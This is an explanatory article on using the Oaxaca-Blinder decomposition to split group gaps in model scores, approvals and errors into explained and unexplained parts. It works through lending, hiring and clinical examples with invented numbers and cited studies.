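# Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of group gaps in model decisions: what changes when inputs are equalised and what changes when the model is

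## The decomposition and the question it answers

The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is a statistical method that splits a difference in average outcomes between two groups into a part associated with the groups' measured characteristics and a remainder. Labour economists have used it since the 1970s, mostly to study pay, but it applies to any outcome that can be averaged, such as test scores, death rates in two hospitals, or the decisions of a predictive model that screens loan or job applications. When a model makes the decisions, the *group gap* is the difference between the average scores or decisions it gives the two groups.

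Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, report that US mortgage lenders turned down about 18 percent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The average credit score of Black applicants was over 40 points below that of White applicants, and Black applicants tended to borrow more relative to their means. The gap in denials could narrow if the two groups became more alike on paper, or if lenders changed their rule and decided differently on the same file.

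The lender and its regulator can change the decision rule, but making applicants more alike is a job for schools, financial educators and credit bureaus. Bhutta and colleagues are more hopeful about the second approach. They conclude that tougher enforcement of fair-lending law can do little more to shrink the gap, because most of it is associated with differences in credit risk. Supporting or rebutting that argument requires a way to divide the gap into a part associated with applicants' differences and a part associated with the rule.

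American lenders run mortgage applications through automated underwriting systems, which apply the standards of the government-backed institutions that buy, insure or guarantee most mortgages. These systems are not allowed to use race, ethnicity or stand-ins such as neighbourhood. Each is a *group-blind model*, one that does not take group membership as an input. They still recommend approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White applicants.

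The usual tools for explaining a model do not divide a gap either. Shapley values, for instance, assign each input a share of the outcome within a single population, holding the relationship between inputs and outcome fixed. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show why this is not enough with an example of two hospitals. Suppose patients die more often in Hospital H than in Hospital K. H may admit sicker patients, or it may give equally sick patients worse care. To separate these explanations, an analyst has to compare the two patient populations and let the relationship between risk factors and death differ between them.

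### Kitagawa, Oaxaca and Blinder

The idea predates the name Oaxaca-Blinder. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published "Components of a Difference between Two Rates" in 1955. Demographers already knew how to standardise a death rate by calculating what it would be if a population had a standard mix of ages, sexes and races. Kitagawa used the same information to split the difference between two populations' rates into two components. One came from composition (one population is older, say) and the other from the specific rates (people of the same age die more often in one place than in the other). She did not frame this as regression, and *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out that she never called it a decomposition.

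Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, wanted to estimate how much discrimination women workers faced in the United States. Blinder (1973), in *Wage Discrimination*, compared the wages of white men with those of black men and white women. Both arrived at the decomposition through wage regressions, dividing the difference in mean wages between characteristics and coefficients. Blinder concluded that 70 percent of the race gap and the whole of the sex gap were ultimately due to discrimination of one sort or another. Oaxaca and Sierminska write that neither man knew of Kitagawa's paper or of the other's work, although they note that Blinder thanked Oaxaca in a footnote and cited a conference version of his article.

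Many recent papers use the name Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, credit all three authors and note that researchers on fairness in machine learning have also adopted the method. Oaxaca and Sierminska are wary of the merged name. They say Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method coincide only when the outcome is binary, every covariate is a set of categories, and the analyst fits a linear regression to the zero-or-one outcome. An audit of loan approvals can easily meet those conditions, for example if it sorts applicants into credit bands. The auditor can then work from a table of approval rates and headcounts by band, without individual files.

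### The split in symbols

Call the groups A and B. Let $Y$ be the outcome: a wage, a score, or 1 for approval and 0 for denial, in which case its average is the approval rate. Let $Z$ stand for the *covariates*, the variables on which the auditor compares the groups. They are often only some of the *model inputs*, $X$, which are all the variables that the decision rule reads. Write $\mathbb{E}_A$ for an average over the members of group A and $\mathbb{E}_B$ for an average over group B. Finally, let $m_A(z)$ be the average outcome among those members of A whose covariates equal $z$, and $m_B(z)$ the same for B. These two functions are the groups' outcome-covariate relationships. The gap is

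$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[Y] - \mathbb{E}_B[Y].$$

The split also needs the *counterfactual mean*, $\mathbb{E}_B[m_A(Z)]$, which nobody observes directly. This is the average outcome in B if each member received the average outcome of A's members with the same covariates. It combines B's covariates with A's relationship between covariates and outcomes. In practice, the auditor fits a regression to A's data and averages its predictions over the members of B.

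Since $\mathbb{E}_A[Y]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_A[m_A(Z)]$, and likewise for B, subtracting the counterfactual mean and adding it back gives

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A[m_A(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_B[m_A(Z)]}_{\text{explained part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[m_A(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_B[m_B(Z)]}_{\text{unexplained part}}.$$

Both terms of the *explained part* use A's relationship, so any difference between them comes from the groups' covariate distributions. The *unexplained part* uses B's covariates in both terms and therefore reflects only differences between the two relationships. It is the gap that would remain if A had the same covariate distribution as B.

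Group A serves here as the *reference group*, the group whose outcome-covariate relationship prices the covariate differences. The auditor could as well have chosen B, and built the counterfactual mean from A's covariates and B's relationship:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A[m_B(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_B[m_B(Z)]}_{\text{explained part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A[m_A(Z)] - \mathbb{E}_A[m_B(Z)]}_{\text{unexplained part}}.$$

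In the hospital case, one version starts from H's way of treating patients and swaps in K's patients, while the other starts from K's way and swaps in H's patients. Both equations hold exactly, but they generally give different numbers. Quintero and colleagues found intensive-care data where the two versions gave the explained part opposite signs.

Oaxaca and Blinder worked with straight lines. Suppose that $m_A(z) = \alpha_A + \beta_A z$ and $m_B(z) = \alpha_B + \beta_B z$, where $\alpha$ is the intercept (the average outcome when the covariate is zero) and $\beta$ the slope (how much the average outcome rises with each unit of the covariate). Write $\bar Z_A$ and $\bar Z_B$ for the groups' average covariates. With A as the reference group, the general formula becomes

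$$\Delta = \underbrace{(\bar Z_A - \bar Z_B)\,\beta_A}_{\text{explained part}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + \bar Z_B\,(\beta_A - \beta_B)}_{\text{unexplained part}}.$$

The explained part is the difference in means times the reference group's slope. The unexplained part combines the differences in intercept and slope. With several covariates, each product becomes a sum with one term per covariate. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, always puts the line through the point of averages, so the two parts add up to the observed gap. The unexplained part is therefore the observed gap minus the explained part, and Oaxaca (2007), in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, notes that the analyst can compute it without fitting a regression to the second group.

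Some authors prefer three parts. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, the standard survey of the field, give this version alongside the usual one:

$$\Delta = (\bar Z_A - \bar Z_B)\,\beta_B + \big[(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + \bar Z_B\,(\beta_A - \beta_B)\big] + (\bar Z_A - \bar Z_B)(\beta_A - \beta_B).$$

The last term is an interaction, which is positive when A has more of a covariate and also gets more for each unit of it. Rahimi and Hashemi Nazari (2021), in *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method*, observe that the two-part formula with A's slopes includes this interaction in the explained part. The explained part can therefore contain some difference in treatment.

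### A wage example

In an invented example, a firm has two groups of workers. Group A averages 10 years of experience, and a regression of hourly wages on experience gives $12 plus $1 for each year. Group B averages 6 years, and its regression gives $11 plus $0.75 for each year. Average hourly wages are therefore $22 for group A and $15.50 for group B, a gap of $6.50.

On A's line, B's six years of experience give a wage of 12 + 6 = 18 dollars, which is the counterfactual mean. The explained part of the gap is 22 − 18 = 4 dollars, because A has four more years of experience, each worth a dollar on A's line. The unexplained part is 18 − 15.50 = 2.50 dollars, of which 1 dollar comes from B's lower starting wage and 1.50 from B earning 25 cents less for each of its six years. If B is the reference group instead, A's ten years give 18.50 dollars on B's line, so the explained part falls to 3 dollars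 and the unexplained part rises to 3.50.

| Dollars an hour | A as reference | B as reference | Three-part version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained part | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Unexplained part | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Interaction | none | none | 1.00 |
| Gap | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 |

Either part can be negative or larger than the whole gap. Suppose B's workers had 12 years of experience instead of 6 and both wage lines stayed the same. Their average wage would rise to 20 dollars and the gap would fall to 2, but with A as the reference group, the explained part would be minus 2 and the unexplained part 4. B's workers would earn less despite having more experience, and a report that gave only the gap would show half of the difference in pay at the same level of experience.

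Fortin and colleagues decompose the pay gap between American men and women in a national survey. In 2000 the difference in average log wages was 0.233, so men earned about 26 percent more. With men as the reference group, differences in measured characteristics accounted for 0.197 of the 0.233, including 0.137 from lifetime work experience. The remaining 0.036 was not statistically significant.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

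That last figure does not prove that employers had almost stopped discriminating against women, and a large remainder would not necessarily have measured discrimination either. Oaxaca treated the remainder as a measure of discrimination in 1973, but many later authors called it "unexplained" because they worried that the regression had left out something that matters for pay.

Oaxaca accepts this concern, but adds that omitted variables may just as well make discrimination look too small. He also suspects that the term "unexplained" is partly ideological, since nobody applies it to the pay gap between union and non-union workers. He is right about the double standard, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the union pay gap rather than less cautious about the gender pay gap.

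In the mortgage records, Bhutta and colleagues found a difference of about 2 percentage points between Black and White denial rates after allowing for credit score, debt, loan size and other recorded risk factors. This difference is a regression residual, like the unexplained part of a decomposition, and they tested whether it was discrimination. The underwriting systems are not given race, yet their recommendations still differed by race among applicants with the same recorded risk factors. The systems must therefore have used relevant information missing from the records, such as applicants' cash reserves. The least strict lenders also had almost no excess denials of minority applicants. In the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version, Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unrecorded risk accounts for at least some of the difference. It remains unclear how much of the rest is discrimination.

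The unexplained part can also be mistaken for a causal effect, because it has the same form as an average treatment effect, which a medical trial estimates for a drug, with group membership in place of the drug. Fortin and colleagues find the parallel useful for borrowing estimators, but they warn that it rarely supports a causal claim. Nobody assigns people to a race or a sex, and covariates such as schooling may themselves be consequences of group membership. Flachaire and Picard go further and say that the unexplained part in a study of inequality is not a treatment effect, because group membership is not a treatment.

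The explained part can also be over-interpreted, because the decomposition counts a difference in observed characteristics as explained whether or not it results from earlier discrimination. In their guide for health researchers, Rahimi and Hashemi Nazari describe such differences as "acceptable and fair", but nothing in the formula supports either adjective. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the denial gap to applicants' risk characteristics, but say that those characteristics can be traced in part to discriminatory treatment elsewhere, for instance in the labour market. Oaxaca raises the same doubt about women's careers, where a difference in experience or occupation may reflect preference or earlier discrimination.

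The explained part also does not measure the effect of actually making the characteristics equal. In the wage example, four more years of experience might not raise the pay of B's workers by 4 dollars an hour, because experience may only accompany something else that raises pay. Even if experience does raise pay, B's workers would gain only 3 dollars an hour for as long as the firm kept them on their own wage line. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, an application to ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, contrasts the decomposition with mediation analysis, which assumes that the covariates lie on a causal path from group to outcome. The decomposition does not require this assumption, so it cannot support a causal conclusion.

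Fortin and colleagues describe the method as accounting. It can show which factors are large enough to deserve study, but not the mechanism behind them. They also note a problem that grows with the size of the intervention, using an example from the labour economist H. Gregg Lewis. An analyst who wants to know what wages would be without unions may assign union workers the non-union rates. But abolishing unions would change non-union wages too, so those rates would no longer apply.

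## What the two parts mean when the decision rule is known

Labour economists use wage regressions to estimate how thousands of employers set pay on average, because no survey fully records the employers' reasons. If the lender cooperates, the auditor of a credit model can read the formula itself or run it on any applicant, real or invented. The explained and unexplained parts then have exact meanings, which depend on how many of the model's inputs the auditor uses as covariates.

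### Comparing the groups on every input

Let $f(x)$ be the score or approval probability that a group-blind model gives an applicant with inputs $x$. Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the shares of groups A and B that have those inputs. Group A's average is the sum of $f(x)\,p_A(x)$ over all values of $x$, and likewise for B, so the group gap is

$$\Delta = \sum_x f(x)\,\big[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\big].$$

Now suppose the auditor uses every input as a covariate, so that $Z = X$. The average outcome among A's members with inputs $x$ is $f(x)$, because the model gives each of them $f(x)$. The same goes for B. The two outcome-covariate relationships, $m_A$ and $m_B$, are therefore the same function, and the unexplained part is

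$$\sum_x p_B(x)\,\big[m_A(x) - m_B(x)\big] = \sum_x p_B(x)\,\big[f(x) - f(x)\big] = 0.$$

The explained part is the whole gap for any group-blind rule, whether or not the rule is linear or sensible. The choice of reference group, which flipped signs in the hospital data of Quintero and colleagues, makes no difference here because the relationship between inputs and decisions is the same for both groups.

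A hypothetical lender approves each applicant with probability $0.3 + 0.4z - 0.2w$, where $z$ is 1 for a steady income and $w$ is 1 for a home in a low-price postcode. In group A, 70 percent of applicants have a steady income. Of these, 11 percent live in low-price postcodes, compared with 41 percent of the rest of the group. In group B, 50 percent have a steady income, and the corresponding shares living in low-price postcodes are 45 and 75 percent.

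| Income and postcode | Approval probability | Share of A | Share of B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, other postcode | 0.7 | 62.3% | 27.5% | +0.2436 |
| Steady, low-price postcode | 0.5 | 7.7% | 22.5% | −0.0740 |
| Not steady, other postcode | 0.3 | 17.7% | 12.5% | +0.0156 |
| Not steady, low-price postcode | 0.1 | 12.3% | 37.5% | −0.0252 |

The approval rate is 0.54 in A and 0.38 in B, and the last column adds up to the gap of 0.16. Because the formula is a sum, the gap can also be split into a part for each input. Steady incomes are 20 points more common in A and raise approval by 0.4, which accounts for 0.08 of the gap. Low-price postcodes are 40 points more common in B (60 percent against 20) and lower approval by 0.2, which accounts for the other 0.08.

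*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to decision trees, which sort each case through a series of yes-or-no tests. A fixed tree's average prediction can change only if different shares of cases pass the tests. In Californian housing data, one tree's average predicted price was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of that gap arose because high-income areas had more houses with over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses had more than one bedroom.

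The identity also lets the auditor check the audit. If a supposedly group-blind model leaves a remainder after the auditor has accounted for group differences in every logged input, something is wrong. The log may lack an input, the lender may be running a different version of the model from the one it documented, or the auditor may have fitted a linear model to a nonlinear rule.

### Why a zero remainder does not clear the model

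Each term in the sum multiplies $f(x)$, which the lender chose, by a difference in shares, which it mostly did not choose. The whole product counts as explained. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a rule that approved everyone outside the low-price postcodes and refused everyone inside them. It would approve 80 percent of A and 40 percent of B. This crude form of redlining (refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods) would produce a gap of 0.40, and the unexplained part would still be zero.

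*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) discusses a case in which a US court rejected this kind of defence. Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company and applied the rule equally to Black and white employees, so a decomposition on diplomas would have left nothing unexplained. The Supreme Court still found discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the job, and Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools.

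Bohren and colleagues created a gap of this kind in one of their experiments. They sorted workers into two groups at random and had other participants predict how many tasks each worker had completed. The predictors saw only a noisy signal of performance, which the experimenters had raised for one group and lowered for the other. The predictors' assessments of the two groups differed widely even when they could not take group into account. The signal accounted for the whole difference, even though random assignment meant that neither group was more productive.

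A group-blind model can also give almost the same outputs as a model that takes group as an input, yet still have an unexplained part of zero. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe the limiting case, in which hardly any combination of inputs occurs in both groups. The inputs then reveal group membership, so the best predictors with and without group as an input give almost the same outputs.

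Since the gap is a product, changing either factor can close it, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one remedy over another. If B's applicants had the same incomes and postcodes as A's, both groups would have an approval rate of 0.54. If instead the lender stopped using postcode, the rates would be 0.58 and 0.50, and the gap would halve. If it stopped using income as well, both rates would be 0.30.

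They do differ in price. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, study this for the models that tutoring software uses to predict how students will perform. They start from the most accurate predictor that does not read group and remove the gap in its average predictions, still without reading group. The mean squared error then rises by at least

$$\frac{\pi_A\,\pi_B\,\Delta^2}{R^2},$$

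where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the groups' shares of the population and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in group membership that the inputs account for.

Suppose the invented lender's formula is also each applicant's true probability of repaying, and the groups are the same size. Then $R^2$ is about 0.17, and closing the gap raises mean squared error by at least 0.037. The formula's mean squared error is 0.186, against 0.248 for a lender that predicts 0.46 for everyone, so closing the gap undoes about 60 percent of the reduction in error from using the two inputs. Oddly, the corrected score that adds the least error gives 0.73 to steady earners in low-price postcodes and only 0.52 to steady earners elsewhere, because most people in low-price postcodes belong to B.

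Removing the gap from the predictions would leave the gap in actual repayment. Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that a tutor which helps students with low predicted success would, after such a correction, offer less help to the group that is behind. In one network that predicts students' answers, the correction raised the squared error by 0.021 on average. The errors run in one direction for each group, so they matter even though the average increase is small. This is a good argument against equalising predictions between groups, but it doesn't settle whom a lender with accurate predictions should approve, or on what terms.

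### When the covariates are only some of the inputs

An auditor may have a reason to leave some inputs out of the comparison. Postcode is an obvious candidate, and the next section takes up which covariates may count as an explanation. Split the inputs into the covariates $z$ and the rest, $r$, and write $p_A(r \mid z)$ for how common $r$ is among A's members whose covariates equal $z$. Their average outcome is

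$$m_A(z) = \sum_r f(z,r)\,p_A(r \mid z),$$

and B's is the same with $p_B$. Putting both into the formula for the unexplained part gives

$$\sum_z p_B(z) \sum_r f(z,r)\,\big[p_A(r \mid z) - p_B(r \mid z)\big].$$

The remainder comes from the rule's response to the other inputs, $r$, when those inputs differ between people in the two groups who have the same covariates, $z$. It is zero if the rule does not use $r$, or if $r$ is equally common in both groups at every $z$.

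The lender approves 67.8 percent of A's steady earners and 61 percent of B's. Among applicants without a steady income, it approves 21.8 percent of A's and 15 percent of B's. The gap is 6.8 percentage points at both income levels, and this is the unexplained part when income is the only covariate. It equals the postcode penalty of 0.2 multiplied by 34 percentage points, the difference between B's and A's shares of applicants in low-price postcodes at each income level.

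The explained part is 0.092, more than the 0.08 that income contributed before. Within each group, steady earners are 30 percentage points less likely to live in a low-price postcode, so their advantage in approval over other applicants is 0.46 rather than the 0.4 in the formula. Multiplying 0.46 by the 20-point gap between the groups in the share of steady earners gives 0.092. So 0.012 of postcode's original 0.08 has moved into the explained part because postcode is correlated with income.

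With the same rule and applicants as before, changing only the auditor's list of covariates raises the remainder from zero to over two fifths of the gap. Bewley and colleagues give a real example, a random forest that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant by averaging many decision trees. Its average prediction was 0.253 lower for later cases than for those reported in January 1989. They tried to account for this difference using the groups into which a single tree sorts the cases. Whatever the other 99 trees picked up within those groups went into an "unexplained" term. That term was 31.2 percent of the difference with one tree and 0.4 percent with another.

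Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, audited a job recommender developed with the French public employment service that uses hundreds of variables about each job seeker but not gender. They deliberately limited the covariates to what people were looking for and were qualified for, such as occupation, wage, location and hours. Everything else the recommender uses, including work history, skills and CV text, stayed in the remainder. On a 0-to-1 index of how well the top recommendation matched the job seeker's own criteria, women scored 0.028 lower than men overall and 0.011 lower at equal search criteria and qualifications.

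Bied and colleagues regard differences due to preferences as potentially justifiable and the remaining differences as a possible sign of unfair treatment. But the remainder is also a product of two factors, how much men's and women's CVs differ when their search criteria are equal and how much weight the recommender gives to those differences. The same remainder can come from a large weight on a small difference or a small weight on a large one.

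Overlap, the condition that both groups have members at every value of the covariates, becomes important when the covariates are only some of the model's inputs. If they include every input, the auditor can run the model on any $x$, even one that nobody in A has. With a partial list, the auditor has to know how the other inputs are distributed in A at each $z$, which requires data on real members of A with that $z$. Bied and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict gender from job seekers' characteristics, with about 88 percent accuracy, and excluded the people whose gender it predicted with near certainty.

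### When the model reads group

If group membership is itself an input, the rule is $f(x, g)$ and can give different results to two people who are alike in everything else. Comparing the groups on all the other inputs, with A as the reference group, leaves

$$\sum_x p_B(x)\,\big[f(x,A) - f(x,B)\big].$$

An auditor with access to the model can compute this directly, without a regression, by changing the group entry from B to A for each of B's applicants, rerunning the model and averaging the changes in approval probability. If the lender added 0.05 to the approval probability of everyone in A, the gap would grow to 0.21, with 0.16 explained and 0.05 unexplained.

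The choice of reference group matters again when the weight of another input depends on group. Suppose the lender applies its postcode penalty only to B. Approval in A rises to 0.58 and the gap to 0.20. Applying A's rule to B's inputs gives an unexplained part of 0.12, because 60 percent of B would no longer incur the penalty. Applying B's rule to A's inputs gives 0.04, because only 20 percent of A would incur it. Both figures are correct. The first is how much the double standard lowers B's approval rate, and the second is how much A's would fall if the lender extended the penalty to everyone.

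*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) separates a direct term, from the coefficient on group, from an indirect term, from the other coefficients and the groups' average inputs. It measures unfairness in squared units, so there is also an interaction term. In the example with the 0.05 bonus, 0.21² = 0.05² + 0.16² + 2(0.05)(0.16), where the last term is the interaction. This interaction comes from the squaring, while the one in the three-part decomposition comes from different slopes.

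Tierny and colleagues add a term for differences in the spread of the scores, which a decomposition of averages misses. Two groups can have the same average score but very different numbers of people with top scores.

Without access to the model, an auditor cannot easily tell whether it uses group as an input. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, examined scores that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Among people with the same sex, age, charge and record of offences, race had a significant direct effect on the score but not on reoffending. This does not establish that the formula contains race, because any other input that differs by race among such people would produce the same effect.

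### Scores and cut-offs

So far, the invented lender has approved people by lottery, with odds set by the formula. Real lenders more often compare a score with a cut-off, and the gap in approvals can then be very different from the gap in scores. Plecko and Bareinboim give an extreme example. A firm has hired 49 percent of female applicants and 51 percent of male applicants. A model trained on those records, with gender as its only input, scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the firm hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, so a 2-point gap in scores becomes a 100-point gap in hiring rates.

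The decision equals the score plus whatever rounding adds or takes away, so the gap in decisions is the gap in scores plus a gap in rounding. Rounding can make the gap in decisions larger or smaller than the gap in scores. For example, a lender with a very low cut-off approves everyone, so there is no gap in decisions even if the groups' scores differ.

If the formula $0.3 + 0.4z - 0.2w$ is a score, the four kinds of applicant get 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the results at three cut-offs, with income as the only covariate and A as the reference group.

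| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Gap | Explained by income | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.540 | 0.380 | 0.160 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Approved at 0.3 or more | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.252 | 0.082 | 0.170 |
| Approved at 0.5 or more | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Approved at 0.6 or more | 0.623 | 0.275 | 0.348 | 0.178 | 0.170 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves all steady earners and nobody else. Postcode still lowers scores but doesn't change any decision, so income explains the entire gap in approvals. An auditor who decomposed the scores instead of the approvals would report a postcode effect. With a cut-off of 0.6, postcode determines whether each steady earner is approved. The unexplained part also starts to depend on the reference group. In the last row, it is 0.238 with B as the reference instead of 0.170.

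A decision made by applying a cut-off to a model's score is still a function of the model's inputs, so group differences in those inputs account for the whole gap in decisions, whatever the cut-off. This no longer holds if a loan officer can overrule the model, because the final decision then also depends on factors that are not inputs to the model.

An audit of a lender should normally decompose approvals at the cut-off in use, because those decisions directly affect applicants. It should also decompose scores separately if they also set the interest rate, or if the lender is likely to move the cut-off. US law lets firms defend some unequal outcomes as a business necessity, and Plecko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should specify whether that defence covers only the difference already present in the predicted outcome or also the part that rounding adds.

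### Errors

Many audits measure how often the model is wrong about each group, rather than its scores or approvals. The identity fails for this outcome because whether a prediction is wrong depends on both the inputs and what the person goes on to do, and people with identical inputs may do different things.

Let $L_A(x)$ be the average error among A's members with inputs $x$, and $L_B(x)$ the same for B. The gap in errors splits in the familiar way:

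$$\mathbb{E}_A[L_A(X)] - \mathbb{E}_B[L_B(X)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A[L_A(X)] - \mathbb{E}_B[L_A(X)]}_{\text{inputs differ}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[L_A(X) - L_B(X)]}_{\text{outcomes differ at equal inputs}}.$$

If the gap were in scores, $L_A$ and $L_B$ would both equal $f$ and the last term would be zero. When the gap is in errors, the last term is usually not zero, even if the auditor compares the groups on every input of a group-blind model.

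Suppose the lender predicts that steady earners will repay and that others will not. In either kind of postcode, 80 percent of A's steady earners would repay, compared with 70 percent of B's steady earners and 30 percent of everyone else. The model's predictions are wrong for 23 percent of A and 30 percent of B. If B's steady earners repaid as often as A's, the error rate in B would be 25 percent. So 2 of the 7 points correspond to the difference in incomes, and the other 5 to the difference in repayment at equal income. The model makes the same prediction for steady earners in both groups, so those 5 points do not measure unequal treatment by the model. They may reflect a cause of default that the lender never recorded.

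According to Pfohl and colleagues, equalising the inputs to a group-blind model is guaranteed to remove differences in performance only if the true outcome is independent of group once the inputs are known. They tested this on US census data by reweighting the population so that its inputs matched those of each racial or ethnic group. Inputs accounted for much of the difference in performance when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but less when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

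A bad model can pass the test. Pfohl and colleagues note that if the condition holds, even an arbitrarily bad group-blind model will perform equally on both groups at equal inputs. They also warn that selection can invalidate comparisons of performance, which is a serious concern in credit because a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves.

The auditor also cannot produce the missing errors by rerunning the model, because the model can give a prediction for any invented applicant but not a repayment record. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares error rates only over a shared distribution of inputs, which covers cases found in both populations.

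Knowing which term is larger helps developers choose a remedy. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, explain that if the inputs account for a drop in performance, developers typically retrain on existing data, reweighted to resemble the new population. If the outcomes account for it, the usual advice is to collect new data and adjust the model. The upper level of their method splits the gap into a term for baseline variables such as age and sex, a term for the remaining inputs given those, and a term for the outcome given all inputs. The lower level ranks the variables behind each of the last two terms.

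They tried it on two models whose accuracy had fallen in a new population:

| Prediction | Original population | New population | Accuracy | Main term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital within 30 days | All patients | Heart-failure patients | 70% to 53% | Inputs |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 84% to 66% | Outcome given inputs |

In the hospital data, a simple comparison of averages would have flagged nearly every variable. The lower level of the method singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians because over 80 percent of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. In the insurance data, annual income mattered most, perhaps because living costs differ between the states. Neither case compares demographic groups,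 but the same formula applies when A and B are men and women.

Feng and colleagues rank variables by supposing that only some of them had shifted and measuring how well this reproduces the change in accuracy across different kinds of people. They report that a linear Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of the errors ranked their method's top variable last. This comparison is a little circular, because their own definition of importance determines which variable should rank first. In a fairer test, they revised the model using only the top one, two or three variables from each method, and the variables chosen by their method also gave the best performance.

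Much of the same team has since moved from measurement to hypothesis testing. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) write in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that the earlier method needs unrealistically large datasets. An average can also hide large losses. If accuracy is 85 percent in one hospital and 83 percent in another, it may still have fallen by far more than two points for some patients. The new procedure tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more than a set amount of accuracy because of changes in inputs or in outcomes. If so, it tests whether a shift in a small set of variables would account for the loss, and keeps every set that it cannot reject. With little data it will reject few sets, so a long list may only mean that the sample was small.

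Some methods split the errors by something other than inputs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) splits a difference in accuracy between African American and Caucasian patients in intensive care into the part that remains when death rates are equalised and the part due to the difference in death rates. *FairTree* (2026) distinguishes subgroups for which a model errs consistently in one direction from those for which its errors are only more scattered. It treats greater scatter as a sign that the model has learned less about a subgroup, but that doesn't always follow. In the example, B's steady earners are harder to predict than A's, and no model with the same inputs could do better on them.

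## Choosing the covariates that may count as an explanation

The decomposition explains all of the invented lender's 16-point approval gap when the covariates are income and postcode, but leaves 6.8 points unexplained when income is the only covariate. Both figures are correct, and more data would not show which one to report. The auditor has to decide which covariates are *allowable covariates*, meaning that group differences in them are an acceptable reason for different decisions.

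Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders brought this choice into research on automated decisions in 2013. They called the part of the gap that goes with an accepted covariate "explainable" discrimination and the rest "illegal" discrimination. Instead of picking a reference group, they priced covariate differences at the simple average of the two groups' approval rates:

$$D_{\text{expl}} = \sum_z \big[p_A(z) - p_B(z)\big]\,\frac{m_A(z) + m_B(z)}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{illegal}} = \Delta - D_{\text{expl}}.$$

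This is the average of the explained parts calculated with A and with B as the reference group. For the lender, with income as the covariate, the split is again 9.2 points explainable and 6.8 illegal, because steady earners have a 46-point advantage in both groups.

The unexplained part of the gap depends on which covariates the auditor lists, so calling it "illegal" is too strong. A court also need not accept income as a justification just because the auditor listed it.

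### Leaving out too much, or putting in too much

Leaving out a real qualification can make the unexplained part too large, which is a form of omitted-variable bias. The missing cash reserves probably had this effect in the mortgage records of Bhutta and colleagues. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, in which loan officers look at a payment history that is missing from the records.

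The opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias, has attracted less attention. It occurs when the auditor controls for something that should not count as a reason, so that part of the discrimination is counted as explained. Controlling for vocal register in a study of gender would do this, since register is close to a measure of gender itself. Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where controlling for diplomas would have hidden the effect of the diploma rule.

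Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues build a small model of *Griggs* in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the work. Half the employees are Black and half have a diploma, with a negative correlation, $\rho$, between being Black and having a diploma. Experience runs from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to race. Employees with a diploma are promoted with a probability equal to their experience, and those without one are never promoted. The racial gap in promotions is zero among employees with the same experience and diploma status, but averages $\rho/2$ among employees matched on experience alone. If $\rho$ is −0.4, 30 percent of Black employees have diplomas and 15 percent are promoted, compared with 70 percent and 35 percent of white employees. Leaving the diploma out of the comparison therefore gives the 20-point gap that mattered to the Court.

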